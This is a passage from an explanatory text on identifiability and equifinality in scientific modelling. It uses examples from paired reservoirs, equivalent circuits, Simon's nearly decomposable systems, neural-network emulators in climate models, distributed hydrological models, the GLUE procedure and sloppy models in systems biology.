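The two orders differ in where they store the water. Under a steady inflow of 4 mm a day, the fast reservoir holds 8 mm and the slow one holds 20 mm. The upper reservoir therefore holds 2.5 times as much water when it is the slow one, even though the flow at the gauge is exactly the same in both orders.

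### The general linear case

The reservoirs are one case of a rule that covers every linear model with internal storage. Let S(t) now be a list of the amounts in all the stores. The model is

S(t) = A S(t − 1) + B P(t)

Q(t) = C S(t)

The table of numbers A describes how yesterday's storage carries over to today's, B describes how rain enters the reservoirs, and C describes how the reservoirs feed the river. With the fast reservoir listed first, A has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.8), B is (1, 0.5) and C is (0, 0.2).

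A modeller can now replace the stores with mixtures of them. Let T be any table of mixing weights that has an inverse, T⁻¹, which undoes the mixing. The new stores are TS, and substituting them into the equations replaces (A, B, C) with (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹). One unit of rain produces a flow of CAⁿB after n days in the old model. In the new model the flow is

CT⁻¹ (TAT⁻¹)ⁿ TB = CAⁿB

because every T⁻¹ stands next to a T and cancels it. Both models therefore have the same unit hydrograph and, starting empty, give the same flow for any rain.

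For the two reservoirs, the matrix T that turns the fast-first model into the slow-first one has the rows (0.625, 0.75) and (0, 0.4). On day 2 the fast-first stores hold 50 and 65 mm, so the slow-first upper store holds 0.625 × 50 + 0.75 × 65 = 80 mm and the lower store holds 0.4 × 65 = 26 mm, as in the table.

Rain and flow records leave many of a model's numbers undetermined. A model with n stores has n² numbers in A and n each in B and C. Since T can vary in n² ways, the relation between rain and flow depends on at most 2n numbers. That is 4 out of 8 for two stores and 20 out of 120 for ten. The total is lower still if a store never drains towards the gauge, because that store could hold any amount of water without affecting the flow.

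### Foster's and Cauer's circuits

The equivalent circuits that Cauer studied are a physical example. In 1924 the American mathematician Ronald Foster published a theorem that led to a way of designing a circuit of inductors and capacitors from a required impedance, and Cauer soon found another. Let s stand for frequency. An inductor of L henries has an impedance of Ls, and a capacitor of C farads has an impedance of 1/(Cs). Suppose that a designer wants the impedance

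Z = (s⁴ + 4s² + 3)/(s³ + 2s)

Foster's method splits Z into a sum of simpler fractions, and each fraction becomes one link in a chain:

Z = s + 3/(2s) + (s/2)/(s² + 2)

The chain is a 1-henry inductor, then a ⅔-farad capacitor, then a ¼-henry inductor and a 2-farad capacitor side by side. Cauer's method divides repeatedly to give a continued fraction:

Z = s + 1/(s/2 + 1/(4s + 6/s))

This formula describes a ladder circuit, with inductors of 1 and 4 henries along one rail and capacitors of ½ and ⅙ farad as the rungs. Both circuits have four components, but they share only the 1-henry inductor. The two formulas agree at every value of s. At s = 1, for example, both give 8/3.

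### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free measurements, under any inputs the experimenter chooses, would determine its value uniquely. This depends on the model's equations and on which quantities the experimenter measures, so a modeller can check it before collecting data.

For the two reservoirs, a perfect record gives the coefficients 1.3 and 0.4. The fractions that the reservoirs keep each day must add up to 1.3 and multiply to 0.4, so they are 0.5 and 0.8. The record does not show which fraction belongs to the upper reservoir. Modellers call such parameters locally identifiable, because only a finite number of solutions remain.

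Sometimes infinitely many remain. Suppose that a share r of the rain reaches the leaking bucket and the rest evaporates first. Each day the bucket releases a fraction k of its water to the river and loses a fraction d to deep groundwater. The flow is

Q(t) = (1 − k − d)Q(t − 1) + rkP(t)

The record determines only two numbers, 1 − k − d and rk, which is not enough to find the three unknowns r, k and d. If all the rain reaches the bucket (r = 1) and k and d are both 0.1, the equation is Q(t) = 0.8Q(t − 1) + 0.1P(t). The equation is the same if half the rain evaporates first (r = 0.5), k is 0.2 and nothing seeps away (d = 0). Both cases give the same flow forecast, but anyone planning to drill a well needs to know whether half the rain or none of it reaches deep groundwater.

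Inputs and outputs cannot reveal exactly which weights a neural network uses, because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. A network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons therefore usually has at least 3,628,800 sets of weights that compute the same function.

A parameter is practically identifiable if the available record, with its errors and gaps, determines its value closely enough to be useful. Structural identifiability does not guarantee this. If the reservoirs had residence times of 2.5 and 4.5 days instead of 2 and 5, the same storm would produce 8.9, 12.2, 12.7 and 11.8 mm on the first four days instead of 10, 13, 12.9 and 11.6. The two sets of flows differ by 11% on the first day and by less than 8% on each of the next nine. With a gauge accurate only to about 10%,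 a single storm would hardly distinguish the two pairs of residence times.

The timing of the record also matters. Twenty days after the last rain, the fast reservoir has kept about a millionth of its water, so a record that starts then contains almost no information about it. To test how well the data constrain a parameter, modellers often fix it at a series of values, refit all the others each time and see how much the fit worsens. If the fit hardly worsens over a wide range, the data barely constrain that parameter. More storms and better gauges can fix this, but no amount of rain and flow data would reveal the order of the reservoirs. Hydrologists use the term equifinality when many versions of a calibrated catchment model fit the data well.

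### What narrows the choice

The most direct remedy is to measure something inside. A gauge between the reservoirs would show their order within a day of the storm, because it would record 50 mm if the fast reservoir came first and 20 mm if the slow one did. In the general model, the gauge adds a second output, and T must now leave both outputs unchanged. Other questions about the inside would remain open, however. For example, if the upper reservoir itself consisted of two basins, the gauge would not show which came first.

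Acting on one part of a system can also reveal its internal arrangement. An experimenter who could pour 100 mm into the lower reservoir alone would see 20 mm leave on the first day if it were the slow one and 50 mm if it were the fast one. A storm confined to the lower valley might show the same difference. Removing components could also distinguish the two circuits. Removing either the 1-henry inductor or the ⅔-farad capacitor from Foster's chain breaks the circuit and stops all current, whereas in Cauer's ladder only removing the 1-henry inductor does.

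Knowing how the system was built can rule out some candidates without any experiment. One choice of T turns the two reservoirs in series into two side by side that never exchange water. This arrangement reproduces the outflow exactly, but 133% of the rain must enter the slow reservoir and −33% the fast one. A hydrologist can dismiss it because a reservoir cannot receive a negative amount of rain. Circuit designers likewise reject expansions that need components with negative values, unless they can get the same effect with transformers or amplifiers.

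That reasoning does not rule out either order of the reservoirs in series, since both are physically possible. A map showing a large lake upstream of a small pond might settle the order. But if the map is wrong, the mistake cannot be detected from the flow record, because the wrong model fits as well as the right one.

### When the ambiguity matters

A forecaster may reasonably reply that this ambiguity does not matter, because if two models give the same flow for every rainfall, choosing the wrong one cannot spoil a forecast of the flow. The ambiguity can even help. Ashby pointed out that an engineer who wants to know how a massive wheel will behave can build a circuit that obeys the same equation and read the answer from a meter, or ask a mathematician to solve the equation.

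The reply is sound as long as the forecaster only wants the flow at the gauge, water enters where it always has, and nobody alters the system. A water company that draws from the upper reservoir needs to know more than the flow at the gauge, because in dry weather it must know whether the reservoir holds 8 mm or 20 mm.

Suppose next that engineers drain the upper reservoir and route the river straight into the lower one. In the model with the fast reservoir first, only the slow one remains, and a 100 mm storm produces flows of 20, 16 and 12.8 mm. In the model with the slow reservoir first, only the fast one remains, and the flows are 50, 25 and 12.5 mm. The two models agreed on every past and future flow in the old river, so no statistical test on its record could have favoured either, but they now predict flood peaks of 20 and 50 mm.

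Heavier rain can make it possible to tell the models apart, even if nobody intervenes in the river. Real reservoirs are linear only within limits. If the upper one spills over once it holds 30 mm, a steady inflow of 8 mm a day fills it to only 16 mm in the fast-first order. In the slow-first order the same inflow would fill it to 40 mm, so it spills. As long as the inflow stays below 6 mm a day, the upper reservoir never spills in either order, and both models would fit decades of such data equally well.

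## Setting aside the workings of one part

A forecaster who needs only the flow at the gauge doesn't need to know the order of two upstream reservoirs. Modellers often deliberately ignore the workings of parts they understand well, because a large model has too many parts to think about at once. Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues (2022), in *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?*, estimate that a typical global climate model has about 20 million grid points and takes 3 million time steps to simulate a century. Black-boxing lets one group improve the clouds in such a model while another works on the ocean.

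### From drawing a boundary to reopening the box

In the earlier example, a flood forecaster needs the flow at a town bridge and represents the upstream dam by a rule. The forecaster first draws a boundary around the dam and its reservoir, then lists everything that crosses it. This list is the interface. Here it has one input, the river's inflow, and one output, the water released.

The next step is to test the part alone. The forecaster takes a simple rule, such as "release whatever comes in, up to 50 cubic metres a second, and store the rest", applies it to the recorded inflows and compares the results with the dam's log. If they agree, the forecaster can use the rule to represent the dam in the river model without considering the gates and spillways.

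The box stays closed until the whole model predicts something wrongly. Suppose the river at the bridge rises a day earlier than predicted. A gauge just below the dam shows 120 cubic metres a second on a day when the rule gave 50, so the fault is in the dam rule, not in the channel below it. The forecaster reopens the box and learns that the operators partly empty the reservoir when they expect heavy rain. The weather forecast is therefore another input that crosses the boundary, but it was missing from the list of inputs. Adding it repairs the rule and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

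Testing parts separately can save a lot of work. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone who can only try whole combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Testing a single module works like the click, since it shows that one part is right before the others are.

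Simon made a similar point about construction with two imaginary watchmakers, who each make watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work each time. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 2,000.

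### Nearly decomposable systems

This helps only if the system can be divided into parts that can be studied separately. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the links inside them. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

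A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The table gives the strength of the heat flow between each pair of cubicles, using values like Simon's.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Let a strength of 1 mean that a cubicle warms by 0.01 degrees an hour for each degree by which its neighbour is hotter. If A1, A2, B1 and B2 also stand for the temperatures, then

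rate of change of A1 = 1.00 × (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1)

rate of change of A2 = 1.00 × (A1 − A2) + 0.01 × (B2 − A2)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the difference within room A:

rate of change of (A1 − A2) = −2.01 × (A1 − A2) + 0.01 × (B1 − B2)

In this equation, the difference between A1 and A2 halves roughly every 21 minutes, almost regardless of what happens in room B, so over a few hours an observer can study room A by itself.

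Averaging the two equations instead makes the strong terms cancel, because A2 gains whatever heat A1 loses to it. What remains is

rate of change of A's average = 0.01 × (B's average − A's average)

The individual cubicles have disappeared. B's average changes at the same rate in the opposite direction, so the gap between the rooms halves about every 35 hours. Over days, all that room B needs from room A is a single number. Starting from four different temperatures, the equations give these results in degrees:

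| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 hours | 24.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 1 day | 23.1 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 5 days | 20.5 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

Someone who ignored room B would predict 25 degrees throughout room A after three hours, an error of only 0.3 degrees. If both cubicles in room A had started at 25, every figure from three hours onwards would be the same.

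The averages separate exactly here because the links are symmetrical. If the only link between the rooms were between A2 and B1, A's average would depend on those two temperatures, but within hours each would almost equal its own room's average. Simon's own table has eight cubicles in three rooms, with uneven links. His general result is that the parts of a nearly decomposable system behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is eventually enough in the building.

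Both simplifications fail if the walls insulate poorly. With links of 50 between the rooms, the gap between the averages would halve every 42 minutes, and the rooms would exchange much of their heat before either had settled. Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought many natural ones are. In economics he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most industries.

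### A radiation code and its reference calculation

Balaji and colleagues write the rate of change of the atmosphere and ocean in a climate model as a sum of contributions from the fluid motions that the grid can resolve, outside influences such as sunlight, and a series of separate modules. Many modules are parameterisations, simplified formulas that stand in for processes too small or too complex to compute directly. Each module takes the current state and returns its contribution to the sum, so a modeller can rewrite one without changing the code of the others.

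This works well for the module that calculates radiation in cloudless air. Gases such as water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation at a great many narrow wavelengths, called lines. A line-by-line calculation treats each one separately, which is far too slow for a climate model, so the module groups them into broad bands. The climate scientist Isaac Held reports in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005) that modellers systematically test the broadband results against line-by-line ones, which rest on laboratory studies and field measurements. When new measurements change the underlying data, the correction eventually reaches the climate models. An oceanographer can therefore use the module without knowing any spectroscopy.

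A clean interface would not have been enough without that reference calculation. Held contrasted clear-sky radiation with deep moist convection, the rising of warm, damp air in thunderclouds. Several major observing campaigns had produced little agreement on how to represent convection, and he called the work on such modules engineering, or even "tinkering". He hoped that simulations fine enough to resolve clouds would help. Modellers now use such simulations to train neural networks.

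### Emulators

When a module of a larger model is accurate but too slow, an emulator can replace it. An emulator is a fast fitted model that imitates the outputs of the slow code. Jing, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme and its performance in operational reforecast*, trained a neural network to imitate a standard radiation code in the China Meteorological Administration's global forecasting system. They trained it on columns of air with and without cloud and placed physical limits on its outputs. In a two-month trial on past weather, with forecasts of up to ten days, the emulator was about as accurate as the original code and eight times as fast. If radiation took half of a forecast's computing time, this speedup would shorten the whole run by 44%.

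Cosmologists use emulators to find out which properties of the universe best explain the observed distribution of galaxies. They have to test a vast number of combinations of parameters, such as the density of matter, and each combination would otherwise need its own simulation of millions of particles attracting one another by gravity. Katrin Heitmann and her team ran only 37 simulations, varying five parameters, and fitted a statistical model that interpolates between them. On ten test cases, the emulator reproduced to within 1% a standard measure of how matter clusters.

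Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise a distinction that the philosopher Helen Meskhidze drew from work of this kind. She separates black boxes, whose workings the investigator does not know, from the "method of ignoration", in which the investigator deliberately ignores details that seem not to matter for the purpose. Modellers usually call this method black-boxing. The older name, "method of ignoration", comes from a physics textbook by William Thomson and Peter Tait. James Clerk Maxwell, reviewing that book in 1879, argued that if a variable has no effect on the rest of a system's motion, nobody can find its value by observing that motion, and the scientific course is to ignore it.

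Maxwell's variables are like the order of the two reservoirs, which no one could infer from the flow record. The cosmologists are in a stronger position because they wrote the physics into the simulations and set it aside only to save computing time. Meskhidze therefore denies that their emulators are black boxes in her sense. She argues that an emulator can help explain why matter in our universe is distributed as it is, by identifying the parameter values behind that distribution. To explain why matter clusters under so many different values, cosmologists must return to the simulations, where gravity amplifies small irregularities.

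An emulator can interpolate incorrectly even when the physics behind it is known, which is why the ten test cases matter. Doboszewski and Elder would trust opaque methods in black hole imaging only where other methods provide independent checks. They also warn that a learned model can inherit problems from the simulations used to train it. Astronomers do not fully understand why their simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, succeed or fail, which limits what a network trained on them can contribute.

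### Conditions for leaving a part closed

Black-boxing a part is safe when the interface lists everything that crosses the boundary, the part has only weak links to the rest of the model, and the model stays within the range where the part has been tested. Two recent projects put neural networks into the climate model ICON and had trouble with all three conditions.

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, wanted to replace the convection module of the climate model ICON with a network. Their training data came from another climate model, whose outputs combined the heating from convection and radiation. ICON already has a radiation module, so a network trained on those outputs would have made ICON count the radiative heating twice. They recalculated the radiative heating separately and subtracted it before training. The data also include some rain that does not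 come from convection, and they acknowledge that ICON might still count some of that rain twice.

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) replaced the module for cloud microphysics, which covers the formation, growth and removal of water droplets and ice particles. Their network has the same interface as the conventional code, so a user can choose between the two with a switch when starting a run. For each grid cell, the network receives the pressure, the temperature and the amounts of water vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail). It returns the rates of change of all of these except pressure.

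Sarauer and colleagues trained the network on data from a global simulation with a 5 km grid, averaged to the climate model's 80 km grid, so that it could learn some effects of air movements too small for the coarser grid. The network therefore does not simply emulate the old module at its usual resolution. They tested different versions alone, on data held back from training, and then ran them inside ICON. The score R² is usually calculated by the same formula as the NSE.

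| Training samples | Parameters in the network | R² when tested alone | Time before the coupled model became unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.71 | 2 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.74 | at least 10 years |

Versions with better scores mostly ran longer, but the scores of a model that failed in 5 days and one that lasted a decade differed by only 0.07, and the version that scored 0.71 outlasted the one that scored 0.72. In the separate test, the network received correct inputs every time, but inside ICON its inputs depend partly on its own earlier outputs, as in an ARX model that runs without gauge readings, so small errors can build up.

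Some of these errors produced physically impossible values. Without a rule against negative amounts of water, the simulations crashed within days. Sarauer and colleagues added that rule and another that kept the rates of change within the range seen in training. The corrections typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at any time step, but the model could not run stably for ten years without them.

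The training data covered 12 days in January 2020. Sarauer and colleagues expected this to be enough because the data came from the whole globe and cloud processes depend on local temperature, pressure and moisture rather than the date. After calibration, the model with the network had an error score of 0.14 against January observations, the same as the conventional version. For July, its score was 0.47, compared with 0.21 for the conventional version. They suspect that the network had overfitted to January conditions, but have not yet tested this by training it on July data too.

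The new module also affected other modules, and Sarauer and colleagues had to recalibrate parameters in them to bring the whole model back into line with observations. For example, in the module that calculates how clouds affect radiation, they raised the assumed number of droplets in high clouds over land from 21 to 56 per cubic centimetre, although nothing new had been discovered about droplets. The interface had stayed the same, but the parts were too closely linked for one to change without the others, and repeated adjustments of this kind can gradually erode a model's modularity. The finished model reproduced the observed climate about as well as the conventional one, and its long-term average errors were no smaller.

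Heuer and colleagues tried to deal with the tested range while the model is running. Their network predicts the size of its own error along with its main outputs. ICON then mixes the network's result with that of the conventional convection module:

result = λ × network + (1 − λ) × conventional module

In one setting, λ, the network's share of the mix, is 1 when the predicted error ranks in the lowest 20% of validation-set errors, and falls steadily to 0 at 60%. A prediction at the 30% mark would be three-quarters network and one-quarter conventional module. Several mixed versions produced better rainfall statistics than the conventional module alone. Both mixed and purely learned versions ran stably for at least 20 years when trained on inputs with added random noise.

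The network learned to predict its own error from the same kind of data from which it learned everything else, so its error predictions may be least reliable in conditions far from that data. Heuer and colleagues accept that a separate detector of unfamiliar conditions might do better there, although it would be harder to use. They also expect that the conventional module could take over more often in a warmer climate. That would protect the simulation from wild extrapolation, but it could change the model's errors partway through a climate projection.

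### Success and inattention

People have little reason to reopen a part that works. Latour wrote in 1999 that scientific and technical work is "made invisible by its own success" and becomes more opaque the more it succeeds. His claim is about people's attention and does not imply that the work is hard to understand. The clear-sky radiation code fits his description only partly, because most climate modellers can ignore the code while a few specialists keep checking it.

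Without such specialists, a part can go out of date unnoticed. For example, a new owner of the dam above the town might keep the reservoir fuller in winter. The forecaster's rule might still work well in ordinary weather, so nobody would have reason to check it until a storm arrived and the reservoir had no room left.

Reopening the box may then require more than checking a formula. The French sociologist Michel Callon observed that opening an inadequate simplification of this kind releases a "swarm of new actors". For the dam, these could include the operators, the power company that buys their electricity and the weather service whose forecasts they follow.

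## Process-based models with more parameters than the data can fix

A forecaster who revisits the dam rule might replace it with equations for the gates, spillways and turbines, and could take many of the numbers they need from the dam's drawings. Hydrologists have no such drawings for a hillside, so when they add flow through soil to a catchment model, they must estimate the new parameters largely from the river's flow. The flow record contains too little information to fix many parameters. The equations remain easy to read, but the user can't tell which of many possible sets of parameter values describes the real catchment.

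### From Freeze and Harlan to SHE

In the late 1960s two Canadian government scientists, Allan Freeze and Richard Harlan, lived in the same apartment building in Calgary and often drove to work together. Freeze recalled that their joint paper grew out of those drives, as Simmons, Brunner and colleagues report in *Commemorating the 50th anniversary of the Freeze and Harlan (1969) Blueprint*. Their 1969 paper proposed a computer model of a whole catchment. It set out equations for water moving through soil and rock, over land and down channels, and joined them at their common boundaries.

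For flow underground, they relied on Darcy's law:

flow = K × (difference in head) / (distance)

Head combines the water's pressure and height, and K, the hydraulic conductivity, measures how readily the soil lets water through. K falls steeply as soil dries. Combining Darcy's law with a water balance gives the Richards equation, which a computer can solve cell by cell. A common version needs five parameters for each soil: the conductivity when the soil is saturated, the most and the least water it can hold, and two numbers for the shape of the curve relating wetness to suction.

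Freeze and Harlan warned that their model would need prohibitive amounts of data, and conceded that the paper was more an "artist's conception" than a blueprint. Freeze ran the first version in 1972 for an imaginary catchment, on an IBM computer with 1.5 million bytes of memory, then one of the most powerful available. A 1974 attempt to model a real hillslope in Idaho had little success.

The British hydrologist Keith Beven built a similar model for his doctorate. He measured the soil properties in a laboratory instead of calibrating them, and applied the model to the East Twin, a 21-hectare catchment in south-west England. Simulating a storm tended to take longer than the storm itself. The model reproduced neither the stream's flow nor the measured water table. Beven did not publish the results until *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?* (Beven, 2001), where he used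 them to explain his later doubts.

Danish, British and French organisations began a larger project in 1976, the Système Hydrologique Européen (SHE). In *How to make advances in hydrological modelling*, Beven recalls raising many of the likely problems at its first meeting. To save computing time, the team calculated flow above and below the water table separately. He says this was the main reason the first applications did not appear until 1986. The Danish partner, now called DHI, later developed the model into the software MIKE SHE.

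Computing power has since become much less of an obstacle. Simmons and colleagues cite a 2010 simulation with about 8 billion cells for a catchment of roughly 1,000 square kilometres, but using more cells does not make it easier to find out what is in the ground.

### Five thousand numbers and one gauge

Suppose a modest model of this kind has 1,000 cells, each with its own five soil parameters. The model then has 5,000 parameters to fit to one flow record. Ten years of daily flows provide only about 3,650 values, and these contain less information than the same number of independent measurements, because the flow on one day is usually close to the flow on the day before. Some parameters would stay undetermined however long the record became, as the order of the two reservoirs did.

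Trying every combination of parameter values is infeasible. Even with only a high and a low value for each parameter, 20 parameters require about a million runs, and 5,000 parameters require a number of runs that is 1,506 digits long.

Modellers therefore rarely fit each cell separately. They might divide the catchment into four soil types and give all cells of a type the same five values, which leaves 20 numbers. They can take starting values from soil maps and published tables. Beven warns that these published values come from fitting models to observations at other sites. A conductivity that worked on one hillside and a storage capacity that worked on another may give poor results together, even if each was the best value at its own site.

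### What a grid cell averages away

*Changing ideas in hydrology* (Beven, 1989) began as a commentary on the first SHE applications. In it, Beven argued that most users in practice treated physically based models as "lumped conceptual models at the grid scale". A lumped model treats an area as a single unit, and a conceptual model represents its behaviour with simple stores, as the leaking bucket does. On this view, a model with 1,000 cells behaves more like 1,000 leaking buckets than its equations suggest.

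Darcy's law describes flow through a soil sample that fits on a laboratory bench, while a grid cell may be hundreds of metres across and contain clay, sand, roots and wormholes. Because the equations are nonlinear, using average soil properties in them does not give the average flow. Suppose half of a cell can absorb 5 mm of rain an hour and the other half 35 mm, so the average capacity is 20 mm an hour. If no water runs from one half to the other, the cell behaves as follows.

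| Rain (mm/hour) | Runoff from the tight half | Runoff from the loose half | Average runoff | Single capacity that gives this runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

A model that used the average capacity of 20 mm would predict no runoff from the first two storms. The modeller can calibrate an "effective" capacity instead, but the right value depends on how hard it rains, so it is not a soil property that anyone could measure. Like k in the bucket model, it is fitted to make the output match the observations under the conditions of the record.

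A finer grid would leave less variation inside each cell but create more cells to describe, and a formula for the variation would have parameters of its own. Beven argues in *Towards an Alternative Blueprint for a Physically-Based Digitally Simulated Hydrologic Response Modelling* that research into why soils vary offers only limited help, because each refinement needs more measurements. He also found few tests of what these models predict inside a catchment. A 1996 book on distributed modelling appeared to contain only one, which compared predictions on a 500 m grid with the water table at three points in a Danish catchment.

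Simmons and colleagues accept that Darcy's law fails at some scales, but argue that the 1969 paper's main contribution was to join surface water and groundwater in one model, so replacing its soil equation would improve the approach without refuting it. They also point to newer models that match observations, including one of continental Canada that agrees well with measured groundwater levels, river flows and lake levels. One of the four, Edward Sudicky, is affiliated with the company behind the software used for the Canadian model.

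Agreement with three kinds of measurement is much better evidence than agreement with one gauge, but it does not establish that the conductivity in a given cell is that of the ground there. A review of the project's first 30 years, *Système Hydrologique Européen (SHE)* (2010), concluded that the scientific problems of variation within cells, scale and uncertainty were fundamentally unresolved, and that no hydrological model had yet simulated accurate results "for the right reasons" at all scales and for all internal variables.

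### Equal fits to the past

Two parameters are enough to show why this matters for prediction. In many catchments only part of the land sends storm water to the river. A simple model for a storm is

runoff = contributing area fraction × runoff fraction × rain

The contributing area fraction is the share of the catchment that supplies storm water, and the runoff fraction is the share of the rain on that area that reaches the river. One version of the model uses 0.5 and 0.4, and another uses 0.25 and 0.8. The two fractions multiply to 0.2 in both versions, so both turn 50 mm of rain into 10 mm of runoff. They therefore fit every past record equally well.

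Suppose developers cover the contributing area with roads and roofs, which raises its runoff fraction to 0.9 and leaves its size unchanged. The first version predicts that 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the rain will run off, and the second predicts 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. For the same 50 mm storm, the predictions are 22.5 mm and about 11.3 mm of runoff. An engineer sizing a culvert for the new estate would get two answers, one twice the other, and could not use the flow record to choose between them.

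Hydrologists call this equifinality, meaning that many parameter sets or model structures match the observations about equally well. Here the match is exact because only the product affects the flow. In larger models it is usually approximate, because a change in one parameter can largely offset changes in several others.

Beven argues that equifinality would remain even in a perfect model, whose equations correctly describe every process in a catchment. Someone would still have to supply the properties of the particular catchment's soil and rock, most of which nobody can see. With the measurements available in practice, many sets of values for these properties would give acceptable results. Better equations can still help, but they cannot replace measurements of the catchment itself.

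### The GLUE procedure

Around 1980 Beven was working in Virginia with TOPMODEL, a catchment model simple enough to run many times on the computers of the day. He tried random parameter sets and found that many gave roughly equivalent results. A group at the University of Arizona responded to results like these by developing better ways of searching for the best parameter set. Beven and Andrew Binley instead gave up the idea of a single best set and, in 1992, published a method for using many at once, which they named Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE).

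The modeller begins by choosing a plausible range for each parameter and drawing many sets at random from those ranges. The computer runs the model with each set and scores the result against the observations. Sets that score below a chosen threshold are "non-behavioural", and the modeller rejects them. Each remaining set receives a weight in proportion to its score:

weight = its score / sum of the scores of all the sets kept

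All the surviving sets then make the prediction, and their weights turn the separate answers into a distribution.

Suppose three storms of 10, 20 and 40 mm produced 2, 5 and 8 mm of runoff. The table shows GLUE applied to the two-parameter model with six parameter sets, using the NSE as the score and 0.7 as the threshold. A real study would use thousands of sets.

| Contributing area fraction | Runoff fraction | NSE | Weight | Predicted share of rain running off after sealing |
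|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.225 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.54 | rejected | – |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 | rejected | – |

For the old catchment, the four surviving sets give runoff of 20% to 24% of the rain. For the sealed one, they give 22.5% to 72%, with half the weight at or below 36%. A single calibrated set would have hidden this spread. The table also illustrates a common finding of GLUE studies, that a parameter value is seldom good or bad on its own. A runoff fraction of 0.4 appears in both the best-scoring group and the worst set.

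Critics object to the informal scoring. Statisticians normally derive a likelihood from an explicit description of the errors, whereas a GLUE user may weight the sets by the NSE and choose the threshold by judgement. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted a fifth set. Beven concedes that with informal scores the ranges are not probabilities. They depend on the modeller's choice of model structures, parameter ranges, scores and input data, although GLUE does require the modeller to state those choices. He defends the informality by arguing that standard methods tend to assume that one of the candidate models is true.

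The ranges can also fail to contain the true value. Beven describes a study in which the model started the snowmelt at the wrong time. For a long period the GLUE limits ran parallel to the observed flow without containing it, because every parameter set that was kept had the same error. GLUE is also of little use with 5,000 free parameters, because no feasible number of random sets would cover the possibilities.

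### How many parameters a flow record supports

In *How much complexity is warranted in a rainfall-runoff model?* (1993), the Australian modeller Anthony Jakeman and the American hydrologist George Hornberger asked how many parameters could be determined from records of rainfall, air temperature and streamflow alone. They studied seven catchments in temperate climates with very different physical characteristics. They first used a nonlinear loss formula to convert measured rain to effective rain, then fitted linear models of increasing complexity. To decide when to stop, they used a statistical measure of how precisely the data fixed the parameters.

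A linear model with two components and four parameters represented all seven catchments well. One component responds quickly to rain and the other slowly, much like a fast and a slow reservoir side by side. Four parameters is also the limit for two linear stores, and the loss formula adds a few more parameters.

Charles Perrin and colleagues (2001), in *Does a large number of parameters enhance model performance?*, tested the same idea on many more rivers. They compared 19 lumped daily models, with three to nine calibrated parameters, on 429 catchments, mostly in France, with others in the United States, Australia, Ivory Coast and Brazil. The models with more parameters fitted the calibration periods better, but they lost that advantage in periods held back for testing. This is the overfitting described earlier for ARX models, and it appeared even with nine or fewer calibrated parameters.

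Michel, Perrin and colleagues (2006), in *Has basin-scale modelling advanced beyond empiricism?*, concluded from such results that fewer than six free parameters are enough to simulate the relation between rainfall and flow. That number applies to flow at the outlet. It does not mean that only six things matter in a catchment, or that six parameters could predict where the soil will be wet or where a pollutant will go.

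### Sloppy models in biology

Systems biologists have the same difficulty as hydrologists. They write equations for the reactions inside a cell, and each reaction has rate constants that are hard to measure in living tissue. In *Universally sloppy parameter sensitivities in systems biology models* (2007), Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of this kind and calculated how much each model's output changes when its parameters move slightly from their reference values.

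A combination of parameters is called "stiff" if a small change to it noticeably alters the output, and "sloppy" if even a large change hardly alters it. In the runoff model, raising both fractions by 10% raises the runoff by 21%, so that combination is stiff. Multiplying one fraction by 1.1 and dividing the other by 1.1 leaves the runoff the same, so that combination is completely sloppy.

For a model with many parameters, the calculation finds a set of independent directions, each a combination of the parameters' logarithms. Near the best fit,

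increase in error ≈ ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where d₁ is the distance moved in the first direction and λ₁ measures how steeply the error rises that way. The distance that the data allow is proportional to 1/√λ. Every model in the collection had λ values spread fairly evenly over a huge range, and in most of them the largest was more than a million times the smallest. A ratio of a million allows a thousand times more movement in the sloppiest direction than in the stiffest. If the data fix the stiffest combination to within 1%, the sloppiest could, on this approximation, be wrong by a factor of about 22,000.

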